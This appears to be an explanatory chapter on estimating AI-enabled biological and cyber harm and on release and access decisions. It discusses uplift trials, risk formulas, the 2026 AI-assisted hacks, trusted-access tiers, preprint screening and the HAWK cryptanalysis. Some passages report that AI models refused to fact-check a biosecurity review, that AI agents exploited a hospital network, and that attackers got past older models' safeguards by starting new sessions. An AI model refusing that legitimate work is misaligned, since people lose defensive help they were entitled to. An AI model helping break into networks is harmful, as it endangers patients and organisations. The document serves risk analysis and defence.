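Researchers cannot ethically let volunteers make a dangerous pathogen, which limits how realistic these studies can be. Active Site's participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, which made their work easier than actually making a pathogen. But they also worked alone, couldn't study at home and had to stop after eight weeks, which made it harder.

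Volunteers paid by the hour are a poor model of a determined group, which could practise for a year, divide up the work and recruit someone who already has the practical skills. But such a group would also have to hide its purchases and might not be able to ask a supplier for help. A single trial can't show which of these differences matters most. Researchers could learn more by adding conditions that reproduce some of them, for example by giving some participants three more months or letting teams of novices work with one experienced technician.

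## Estimating harm in the real setting

An uplift trial measures how much a model improves people's results on a task. To estimate harm, a risk analyst also needs to know how many people would try to cause it, what else they would have to do, how much damage they would do if they succeeded, and who might stop them.

Like a capability test, the estimate starts with a threat scenario. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a similar starting point for biological threats, since policymakers need to understand how harm comes about before choosing where to intervene. The scenario has to be specific enough for the analyst to list the steps in the attack. "Criminals use AI to attack hospitals" is too vague, but "Five criminals with no inside help try to lock a medium-sized hospital's computers and demand a ransom" is specific enough. If the attacker were an employee with a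 valid password, the list would be shorter and a model might add very little.

### The formula and a four-step example

The basic formula is:

expected harm = attempts × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ) × harm per success

Here *p*₁ is the probability that attackers complete the first step, *p*₂ is the probability that they complete the second after completing the first, and so on. The analyst estimates each probability for attackers with the model and for attackers without it.

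Suppose that criminals make 200 such attempts a year and that each success costs a hospital £2 million. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Case | Find a flaw | Write a program that exploits it | Spread through the network | Lock the computers and defeat the backups | Product | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Model always finds a flaw | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 2 |
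| Model helps write the program | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 5 |
| The same, with better backups | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 2.5 |

Attackers already find a flaw in half their attempts, so a model that always finds one would only double the risk, despite getting a perfect score on a test of that skill. They write the program successfully in only a tenth of their attempts, so a model that succeeds half the time would multiply the risk by five, and one that always succeeds would multiply it by ten. Testers therefore look for the steps that people find hardest today.

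Defenders can use the same list. If better hospital backups halve the last probability, they halve the risk, even though the model is as capable as before. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for biology, matching policies and technical measures to the steps of creating a biological threat.

### Marginal risk

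Marginal risk is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. In the example, a model that helps write the program adds four successful attacks a year, or £8 million of harm.

The marginal risk depends on why hospitals bought the better backups. If they would have bought them anyway, the backups belong in both cases. The expected number of successes is then 2.5 with the model and 0.5 without it, so the model adds 2. If hospitals bought them only because of the model, 2.5 should be compared with the original 1, so the model adds 1.5. Defenders may also use the model. If they repaired so many flaws that attackers found one in only 10% of attempts, the product would fall back to 0.005 and the marginal risk would be zero.

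The result also depends on what attackers could use instead of the model. A developer that compares its new model only with a rival's existing one can truthfully report a small added risk, even while the total risk grows substantially over successive models. If ten models in a row each raise the risk by 10% over the one before, the total grows by a factor of about 2.6. Analysts should therefore also compare the new model with the tools available at a fixed date.

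### Where simple multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the average success rates of separate steps can badly underestimate the risk. Suppose one group in ten is skilled enough to complete two difficult steps, and the other nine can complete neither. Each step has an average success rate of 10%, so multiplying gives 1%. The true rate is 10%, because every group that completes the first step also completes the second. Multiplying gives the right answer only if the analyst uses conditional probabilities, meaning each step's success rate among groups that completed the earlier steps. These are hard to obtain from tests that start each step afresh.

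AI agents make it harder to estimate harm from separate tests of each step. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that agents may increasingly coordinate several specialised biological tools across a whole workflow, from planning experiments to automating laboratory work. An agent that keeps track of the whole project could improve several steps together, and separate tests would miss part of that effect. A step can also make every later one harder, as when a clumsy break-in alerts the security staff.

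Attackers also have other methods available. Suppose the criminals could buy a stolen password, which works 2% of the time, instead of looking for a flaw, which works 0.5% of the time without the model. Without the model, they would buy the password. If the model raises the success rate of looking for a flaw to 2.5%, that method becomes five times as likely to work, but the criminals' best chance of success rises by only a quarter, from 2% to 2.5%.

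Uplift trials fix the number of participants, so they can't show whether a model would attract more attackers. Suppose 200 attempts each have a 2.5% chance of success, and the model makes attacks easy enough that less skilled attackers make another 800 attempts, each with a 0.5% chance. Successes would rise from five to nine even though the average success rate would fall from 2.5% to 0.9%, so an analyst who tracked only the rate would wrongly conclude that the danger had fallen.

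Finally, the harm from each successful attack can change with the number of attacks. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that Sygnia, an Israeli company that helps organisations recover from break-ins, reached full capacity on 29 October. Victims who can't get such help will probably take longer to recover. But TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* describes hackers who were themselves too busy to collect ransoms. Breaking into networks faster is worth less to a gang that can't keep up with its negotiations.

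### A lone attacker and an epidemic

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, applies this method to one scenario, in which a single person or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. It does not cover attacks by states or attacks using non-contagious agents such as anthrax, which would need their own estimates.

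Righetti's model has six inputs:

- the number of people of a given type
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the chance that someone would catch or stop them
- the chance that such a person would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it did

Righetti estimates these separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else. The estimates draw on past cases of bioterrorism, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews.

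The main AI scenario assumes that, in a randomised trial, AI enables an additional 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. It also assumes that AI helps people write attack plans that an expert panel considers satisfactory. If both happened and nobody added safeguards, Righetti estimates that the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These death figures are averages. In nearly all years nobody would die in such an epidemic, but in a rare year millions might.

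The marginal risk is therefore about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion, the amount OpenAI's safety framework uses to define severe harm. The number of people able to make a virus rises about elevenfold in this scenario, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are not trained biologists and Righetti assumes that non-biologists are less likely to try. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, which is very hard to check.

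The Active Site trial partly tests the first condition. Its results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models produced a gain of 10 percentage points, so those models had probably not reached Righetti's threshold.

Evidence about attempts is scarcer. According to Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), Anthropic has published five case studies of people using its model Claude for work that could contribute to biological weapons. One case involved work, possibly by a state or military research group, on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic banned the accounts. The cases are evidence that some people seek this kind of help, but they don't indicate how many would go on to do the laboratory work. The possible state group would also fall outside Righetti's scenario.

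### What the forecasters expect

Because there are so few attacks to count, analysts also ask people to forecast the risk directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The question concerned a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record, reviewed the Righetti report.

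| Estimate | Event | Annual risk at baseline | Annual risk if AI reaches the stated capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic from a lone attacker | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers, median | The same | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Survey of 46 experts, median | Any human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The brackets give 90% intervals. All three estimates of the increase are between fivefold and sevenfold, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The reviewers were responding to Righetti's report, the Forecasting Research Institute helped run their survey, and biosecurity experts mostly read the same literature. The estimates also cover different events, since a human-caused epidemic can come from sources other than a lone attacker, such as a state.

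The 1.5% annual risk was conditional on several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, so it is not an estimate of the current risk. Recent models far exceed the individual expert baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the troubleshooting condition may well hold now. But the experts gave their answers before seeing how little mid-2025 models helped novices in the laboratory.

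The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing those results. Superforecasters had predicted the trial's results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. This is a reason to include generalists in such surveys, though predicting a trial is much easier than predicting a pandemic.

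The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. In the simplest use of the formula, a fivefold improvement in one step multiplies the risk by five. One possible explanation is that most of the risk comes from people who don't need the help. If novices accounted for a quarter of the risk, and that quarter grew fivefold while the rest stayed the same, the total would double (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2).

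According to the survey summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, measures including AI safeguards and the screening of synthetic DNA orders could cut the raised risk by nearly four-fifths, almost back to its baseline. This is also a forecast, and attackers would look for suppliers who don't screen and models without safeguards.

### From benchmark scores to thresholds

A benchmark score is far from an estimate of any of these percentages. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers to examine what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. It covers benchmarks, uplift trials, DNA-screening results and developers' safety frameworks. In the formula, benchmarks and trials help estimate the probability of particular steps, and screening results help estimate the effect of defences,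 but none of them measures how many people would try.

The benchmarks have limits even for a single step. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* looked at eight developers and found that their public benchmarks saturated quickly and nearly always left out many complexities of real laboratory work.

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined individual tasks for the American research organisation RAND. They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. Many tasks no longer distinguished between models, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risk. These gains are a better reason for concern than a rising average score, but the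 link between those tasks and actual harm is still theoretical.

Safeguards also hindered Turner's review. He asked a group of AI agents to check the draft's facts and statistics, but nearly every model he tried refused because of the subject, so he had to finish the checking by hand. An estimate of what safeguards achieve should count such lost defensive work as well as the attacks they prevent.

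Because nobody can calculate a precise risk from a test, some researchers prefer to agree beforehand on how to respond to each level of capability. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, written for RAND, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose such an "if-then" framework for AI systems made for biology, such as programs that design proteins. The framework links specific hazardous capabilities and their risk thresholds to policy responses, and includes preparations policymakers can make before a capability arrives. Lee and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism ties restrictions to specific advances, and that current rules can't respond to new hazards quickly enough.

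To take an invented example, a rule of this type might allow only verified researchers to use a tool if it can reliably predict which mutations let a dangerous virus escape a vaccine. Testers can check whether the tool has this ability without estimating how many terrorists exist, and the developer can't easily dispute the restriction once the results are in. Participants in the workshops described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly supported such rules and wanted specific, measurable indicators instead of broad hypothetical scenarios.

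Wherever the rule sets the threshold, the choice depends on a view of the risk, even if nobody writes that view down. Testing each tool alone would also miss an agent that combines several tools, each just below its threshold. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 advanced biological tools and rated 13 of them "Red", meaning of high concern. However, in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, Owens (2026) quotes Steph Guerra, lead author of another RAND report, as saying that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

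### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Computer security offers many real attacks to study, which biology fortunately does not. Even so, evidence of real harm can lag months behind test results. Claude Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated networks in April 2026, and the Five Eyes warned of the danger in June. But on 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

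Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", which direct a language model through the stages of a break-in and were originally built for security testing. The attackers combined these frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers, so they didn't need an account with a leading developer.

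*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a well-known type of flaw. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said that many attackers use older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, and that they can start a new session if one attempt fails.

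The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new, but that attackers could exploit them more quickly, cheaply and persistently. In the formula, this mostly raises the number of attempts and the chance of finding a neglected flaw, while the later steps stay much the same. The frameworks are also noisy on a network, which helps defenders detect them, although the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier.

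The agency judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. That doesn't make the expected harm small, because a hospital that runs a ten-year-old program can't become well defended overnight, and an analyst has to estimate the harm to hospitals as they are. Repairs can also cause harm. Johnson mentions outages in the United States that seem to have resulted partly from organisations rushing to fix flaws that AI had found.

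The judgment also applies only to the attacks the NCSC had seen by November. After OpenAI's two Astra models took over Zero Energy, a simulated network with fairly strong security, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours. Basic precautions might stop a smaller share of attacks once criminals have models of that strength.

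### What incident counts can attribute to AI

The rise in attacks is not necessarily a measure of the harm AI has caused. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) cites a Reuters survey of 16 security companies, which reported increases in breaches of between 30% and 100%. Many blamed AI, but not all agreed.

Sixteen companies are a small sample, and each sees only its own clients. They also sell protection against the threat they describe. Once a company can't take more cases, its count stops rising even if attacks increase, while a victim who calls three companies may be counted more than once. The direction of the change is fairly credible because the NCSC, which sells no such protection, also reported it, but the size of the change is much less certain.

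Attackers who used AI might have carried out the same attacks without it. Suppose a country has 100 serious breaches one year and 150 the next, and investigators find that attackers used AI in 90 of the 150. The total rose by only 50, so if nothing else changed, at least 40 of the 90 replaced attacks that criminals would have carried out by other means. Other things may have changed, however. For example, new flaws may have become public, or the police may have broken up a large gang. Defenders may also have used AI to prevent some attacks, in which case the increase of 50 would understate how much AI helped the attackers.

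Investigators can establish AI's involvement in a particular case from the traces its tools leave, although Johnson reports that attackers increasingly build new software for each target, which makes them harder to identify. To estimate AI's overall effect, researchers need a comparison. They could follow similar organisations that differ mainly in how much they expose to the internet, before and after a framework became widely available. A much faster rise in breaches among the more exposed organisations would be better evidence than a national total. Even then, researchers could seldom attribute the increase to one developer's model, because attackers switch between models and often buy access through resellers.

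### Do the numbers give false precision?

Critics object that multiplying guesses produces a number that looks scientific but is still a guess. One table in the Righetti report, for example, puts the annual risk in the AI scenario at 1.05%, with an interval from 0.15% to 12.75%. The top of that range is 85 times the bottom, so the second decimal place is meaningless. Righetti also notes that analysts have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism with similar models. The interval also reflects only uncertainty about the inputs, not the possibility that the analyst forgot a step or that an attacker changes plan in response to the defences.

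A risk estimate without numbers still rests on guesses. Two experts can agree that a risk is "low" when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 100,000. If they give numbers, they can see that they disagree and often what they disagree about. Righetti published the model as an online calculator so readers can enter their own assumptions. A reader who thinks almost nobody would attempt such an attack can enter a lower figure and see how much the estimate depends on it.

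Comparisons are also often more reliable than absolute levels. Righetti assumes that AI changes neither the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic nor the number of deaths if it does. An error in either figure would change the number of expected deaths but not the sevenfold increase. The increase depends on who gains the ability to make a virus and how many of them would try, so further research would help most on those two questions.

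The objection is therefore a good argument against decimal places and single figures, but not against estimating. Righetti draws similar advice from the literature on terrorism, which recommends simple models, a representative range of experts, and a written account of the threat alongside the figures. An analyst following this advice would report the risk in the AI scenario as "about 1% a year, but possibly a tenth of that or ten times as much". That range may be enough to justify a cheap safeguard, but too wide to show whether an expensive one is worthwhile.

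## Deciding what to publish and who gets access

The people who hold a paper, dataset or model have to decide what to release and to whom, often within weeks, no matter how uncertain the risk estimate is.

### Options for each kind of output

A team can release everything, release nothing, delay release, leave out details, or limit access to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. What each option involves depends on the output. For example, anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model on their own computers. With hosted access, users only send requests to a model that the developer runs.

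| Output | Who decides | Delay | Leave something out | Verified users only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Authors, then a preprint server, journal or conference | Warn the people affected first | Report the finding without the method | Open summary, with methods for approved researchers |
| Data | The team that holds them, sometimes under a funder's terms | Wait until a defence exists | Remove the most hazardous records | Researchers apply for access, as they do for some human genetic data |
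| Code | Authors and their employer | Wait until maintainers repair the flaw | Release a version that works only on a weakened target | Share it with defenders |
| Model weights | Developer | Release smaller versions first | Keep hazardous material out of the training data | Lend copies to vetted laboratories, which may leak them |
| Hosted access | Developer, sometimes under government pressure | Let defenders use the model first | Block requests on some subjects | Offer several levels of access |

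Authors often decide for themselves whether a paper becomes public, because preprint servers post papers before peer review. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* that the biology server bioRxiv puts speed ahead of thorough risk assessment. Authors can post there and bypass a stricter journal. If a journal or conference later asks them to remove a method, readers may already have it.

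Each of a project's outputs also needs its own release decision, because most of the danger may lie in one of them. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes a proposal by biosecurity researchers to protect only a narrow range of biological data and leave the rest open. The worrying data link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads, and a model could learn from them to predict those traits.

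Developers who publish weights can't rely much on refusals, since users can retrain the model to stop refusing. Sharma and colleagues cite research in which removing hazardous material from the training data made models considerably harder to retrain for harmful uses. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

### GPT-2's staged release

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

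The two Brown University students published their replica of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. After that, withholding the original did little to stop anyone who wanted a model of that size from getting one. The staged release still gave researchers several months to study the smaller versions and work on detecting machine-written text. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although it might not have noticed successful fake news.

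Rival companies can afford to replicate today's leading models, although students cannot. A delay is therefore most useful when someone has a specific task to finish in the meantime, such as repairing software or building a detector.

### Expected value and precaution

Suppose publishing a result would bring 100 units of benefit and might cause 10,000 units of harm. If analysts estimate the probability of that harm at between 0.1% and 5%, the expected harm is between 10 and 500 units. The expected harm exceeds the benefit when the probability is above 1%, so people who accept the same range can still disagree about whether to publish.

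To maximise expected value, the team needs a single probability. Suppose it spreads its belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it considers 0.1–0.2% as likely as 2–4%. The median is then about 0.7%, which favours publication. But the average is about 1.25%, which favours withholding, because the high values add more expected harm than the low ones take away. The average is the right figure for this calculation, so a team that uses a "typical" estimate such as the median will publish too readily.

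Under a strict precautionary rule, the team would avoid the option with the worst possible outcome, so it would withhold the result however small the probability of that outcome. The same rule would stop much ordinary science. A more reasonable version gives extra weight to irreversible harm and uses the upper estimate when the evidence is too poor to support an average. In this example, the upper estimate is 5%, and the team would withhold the result.

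The calculation changes again if the team can publish in part. Suppose leaving out the method preserves 80 units of benefit and cuts the probability of harm to a fifth. The net results are:

| Probability of harm after full publication | Publish everything | Publish without the method | Publish nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +90 | +78 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | +60 | 0 |
| 5% | −400 | −20 | 0 |

Full publication is now best only if the probability is below 0.25%, and withholding everything is best only if it is above 4%. Partial publication is best over most of the disputed range, so people who disagree about the probability can often still agree on what to do. This depends on the omitted details being hard to reconstruct. If a competent reader can work out the method in an afternoon, the team loses 20 units of benefit and prevents hardly any harm.

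### When others may publish first

Researchers often argue that they may as well publish because somebody else soon will. Let *p* be the probability of harm after full publication and *q* the probability that another team will soon publish the same result anyway. The advantage of publishing over withholding is then

(1 − *q*) × (100 − 10,000*p*).

If *p* is 5% and nobody else is close, publication does 400 units more harm than good. If *q* is 80%, the difference falls to 80 units, because withholding prevents only a fifth as much harm and gives up only a fifth as much benefit. Withholding is still better, so in this simple case the likelihood of rival publication makes the decision less important without changing which option is better.

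It can change the choice if secrecy also does harm. Suppose *p* is 2%, so that publication would do 100 units of net harm, and secrecy would do 20 units of harm by taking up staff time and delaying research. Secrecy is worthwhile if nobody else is close. If *q* is 90%, secrecy prevents only 10 units of net harm and is no longer worthwhile. A careful team that expects a careless one to publish next month can also use the month to warn defenders.

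Several teams can also have the same result without knowing about each other. If five teams each have a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, and decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Teams that know of each other can reduce the problem by deciding together.

### Trusted-access programmes

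AI companies increasingly offer the same hosted model with different safeguards to different users. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, but Anthropic sent requests about computer security and most requests about biology and chemistry to a less capable model. Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, although fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards.

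In October Anthropic widened access for defenders. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers that security professionals can apply for, all of which include the company's most capable models. The public versions still blocked most security work.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) also sets out three levels and shows how responses differ between them. When a user asks for a program that exploits a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers defensive help, while the version for verified defenders writes the program and tests it on a deliberately vulnerable server. When the user asks to run it against a live website, only GPT-5.5-Cyber complies. OpenAI did not intend this model to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, so the levels mainly change the model's behaviour.

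Access to biological capabilities depends more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations the company's mainline models for legitimate work. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires organisations using OpenAI's specialised life sciences model to do research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and use secure systems that only approved staff can access. OpenAI initially offered the model only to organisations in the United States, then opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

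These programmes have a sound basis because a company can judge an applicant's identity and employer more easily than the purpose of one ambiguous request. But they can't exclude every attacker. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of whom intend harm. If vetting stops nine of the ten and wrongly rejects 5% of the other applicants, it still admits one attacker and refuses about 500 defenders. A criminal may also steal an approved user's account, which is why OpenAI requires stronger login security for its more permissive access levels.

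Evidence from biology is less encouraging. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, quote Anthropic's conclusion that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls". Anthropic wants to check institutions as well as accounts, and to keep records long enough to spot misuse. It keeps traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, which also reduces honest users' privacy. Institutional checks could still fail against a state laboratory, which has a real address, real scientists and a plausible medical project.

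### Who is left out

Verification favours organisations that have lawyers, security staff and a well-known name. A small hospital or a university in a poor country may need a model just as much as a large company, but find it harder to prove that it qualifies. AI companies could reduce this unfairness by publishing their criteria, giving reasons for each refusal and letting an independent reviewer hear appeals. They could also reserve places for independent researchers, who might work on a secure computer at a university if their own computers did not meet the requirements.

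Governments can restrict access further. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within days of their launch in June because a US directive barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, but said this process should not become the long-term default.

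Officials may know about threats that a company doesn't, which is a good reason to consult them. But nationality is a poor test of intent. The rule excluded a Dutch hospital's security team as well as a foreign spy, but not an American criminal.

In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen (2026) objects to such control in general and compares the restrictions on closed American models to the US government's attempts in the 1990s to control the spread of cryptography. He wants powerful open models for mathematics and cryptography so that science doesn't depend on companies or governments. His argument is strong for fields in which independent researchers find flaws before anyone gets hurt, but weaker for models that design viruses, because people no laboratory would employ could download and use them.

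### Can AI screen preprints for dual-use content?

Sharma and colleagues tested whether AI could find sensitive papers on bioRxiv, which posts far too many papers for experts to examine them all. They started with the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025. A keyword search for dangerous pathogens, toxins, chemical agents and related techniques kept 2,361 of them, or 4.5%.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then graded the 1,000 most recent of these papers from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered dual-use research of concern, three covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and five covered sensitive technical detail, such as how to produce an agent. The model graded each paper three times, and the researchers flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion was 3 or higher.

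They flagged 232 papers, or 23.2%. Of these, 114 met the threshold for dual-use research of concern, 142 for pandemic pathogens and 53 for technical detail, and some met more than one. If the same share held for all 2,361 papers, the flagged ones would make up about 1% of the original collection. A flag means only that an abstract touches on a sensitive subject, not that anyone could use the paper to cause harm.

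Sharma and colleagues did not check the grades against expert judgments on a large scale, so nobody knows how many flags were false alarms or how many worrying papers the method missed. They offer two weaker checks.

One check was to grade papers that should score low. The average was 0.020 for 500 biology papers that the keyword search had excluded and 0.001 for 500 papers from a server that mostly covers other subjects, compared with 1.162 for papers that had passed the search. The model evidently distinguishes papers about dangerous pathogens from others, but a useful screen has to separate dangerous pathogen research from the much larger amount of ordinary pathogen research.

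The researchers also checked the consistency of the model's answers using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Values ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, and none of the 17 criteria reached the level usually required for reliable conclusions. Agreement was lowest on routes for synthesising or acquiring an agent (0.33) and on details relevant to weapons (0.40), which an editor would most want to catch. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the filtered papers an average of only 0.19, so the choice of model could greatly change the number of flags.

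False alarms are probably common. The worked example in GPT-4.1's instructions is a study of how H5N1 strains from humans, cattle and mountain lions spread among hamsters. It receives 3 points for "enhancement", enough for a flag, although its title describes a comparison of existing strains. Health authorities need such comparisons to recognise a dangerous strain early.

Missed papers are harder to estimate. Even if the model had flagged none of the 500 excluded biology papers, the 95% confidence range for the share of all excluded papers that deserved a flag would still extend up to about 0.6%, or about 300 papers. The model's input also omitted the methods sections, where the most hazardous details usually are. A paper about an AI tool that designs proteins might not name any pathogens, and authors who know about the screen could reword their abstracts.

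AI screening is reasonable for deciding which papers an expert reads first, but not for rejecting papers or declaring them safe. Experts could measure its accuracy by grading the full text of a few hundred flagged and unflagged papers without knowing which ones the model had flagged.

Sharma and colleagues released their annotated dataset so that others could check the work, but a graded list of sensitive preprints could also save an attacker a lot of reading. They could have published the prompts and overall results and given the paper-by-paper grades only to verified researchers.

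### HAWK: a flaw in a scheme nobody used

HAWK was a digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. Such schemes prove that a message or piece of software comes from its claimed source. In May 2026 HAWK was one of the candidates in an American competition to choose new standards (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). The competition depends on people trying to break the entries, and Liu, writing for NIST in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (2025), had encouraged cryptographers to do so.

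Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would speed up an attack, but nobody had found one that worked until the model did. The researcher supervising the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

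Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and shared the work with US government and industry partners before publishing it on 28 July. According to The Hacker News (2026), the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day. By then they had known about the attack for weeks. Doubling HAWK's parameters would have restored its security but made it too inefficient to compete.

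The attack was a serious problem for a proposed standard but did not put any users at risk. It reduced the estimated work to break HAWK-512, a version meant for real use, from 2^150 to 2^108 operations, which is about four trillion times less but still far too much for anyone to carry out. Anthropic released code that attacks only HAWK-256, a deliberately small version the designers had offered as a challenge. The code runs in a little under four hours on a large server, so outsiders can check the result without access to the unreleased model.

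On the same day, Anthropic published an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The attack is still far too slow for anyone to run from beginning to end. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. When a company keeps its model private, it should at least publish code or a proof so that others can check the result.

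Open publication can improve accuracy, as Saarinen's experience shows. On 25 June another team posted a paper that proposed a much faster attack on HAWK and stated that the attack rested on untested assumptions. Saarinen used commercial AI models to program the attack and found a serious flaw within two days. When he doubled the problem size, a quantity closely related to the expected number of attempts grew about 360-fold, whereas the paper's estimate implied roughly eightfold growth. He published his objection on 5 July. Because the original paper was public and gave its method in full, someone outside the team could find the error before anyone abandoned HAWK because of it.

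Other researchers had also come close to the successful attack. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Van Gent says that only one modest step was missing, and HAWK's co-designer Léo Ducas recalls three or four earlier attacks that came very close. Withholding the result would therefore probably have delayed it only briefly. Publication was the right choice anyway, because there was almost no harm to prevent. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers could verify the flaw and remove the danger completely by withdrawing the scheme. The same discovery would have been far more dangerous if everyone had kept quiet until HAWK became a standard.

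Anthropic raises the harder case of an attack on a system already in use. If a model found a way to forge the signatures on software updates for millions of cars, publishing the method at once would help attackers, since replacing the signature scheme in every car might take years. The discoverers should first tell the people who can fix it and agree on a deadline, then perhaps announce that the scheme is unsafe without explaining how to break it. The method might not stay secret for long, because a criminal group or government with a similar model might also spend $100,000 to find it.

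### Why biology may differ

When a scientist finds a mutation that lets a virus such as influenza escape a vaccine, there is no designer to notify who can withdraw the virus or remove the weakness. A new vaccine may take years to reach most people, and an attacker who already has the skill and equipment needs less time to use the published finding. Claims about viruses can also be harder to check safely than claims in cryptography, where outsiders can confirm an attack on a small practice version without endangering anyone. Confirming that a virus is more contagious may require making it, which creates a risk.

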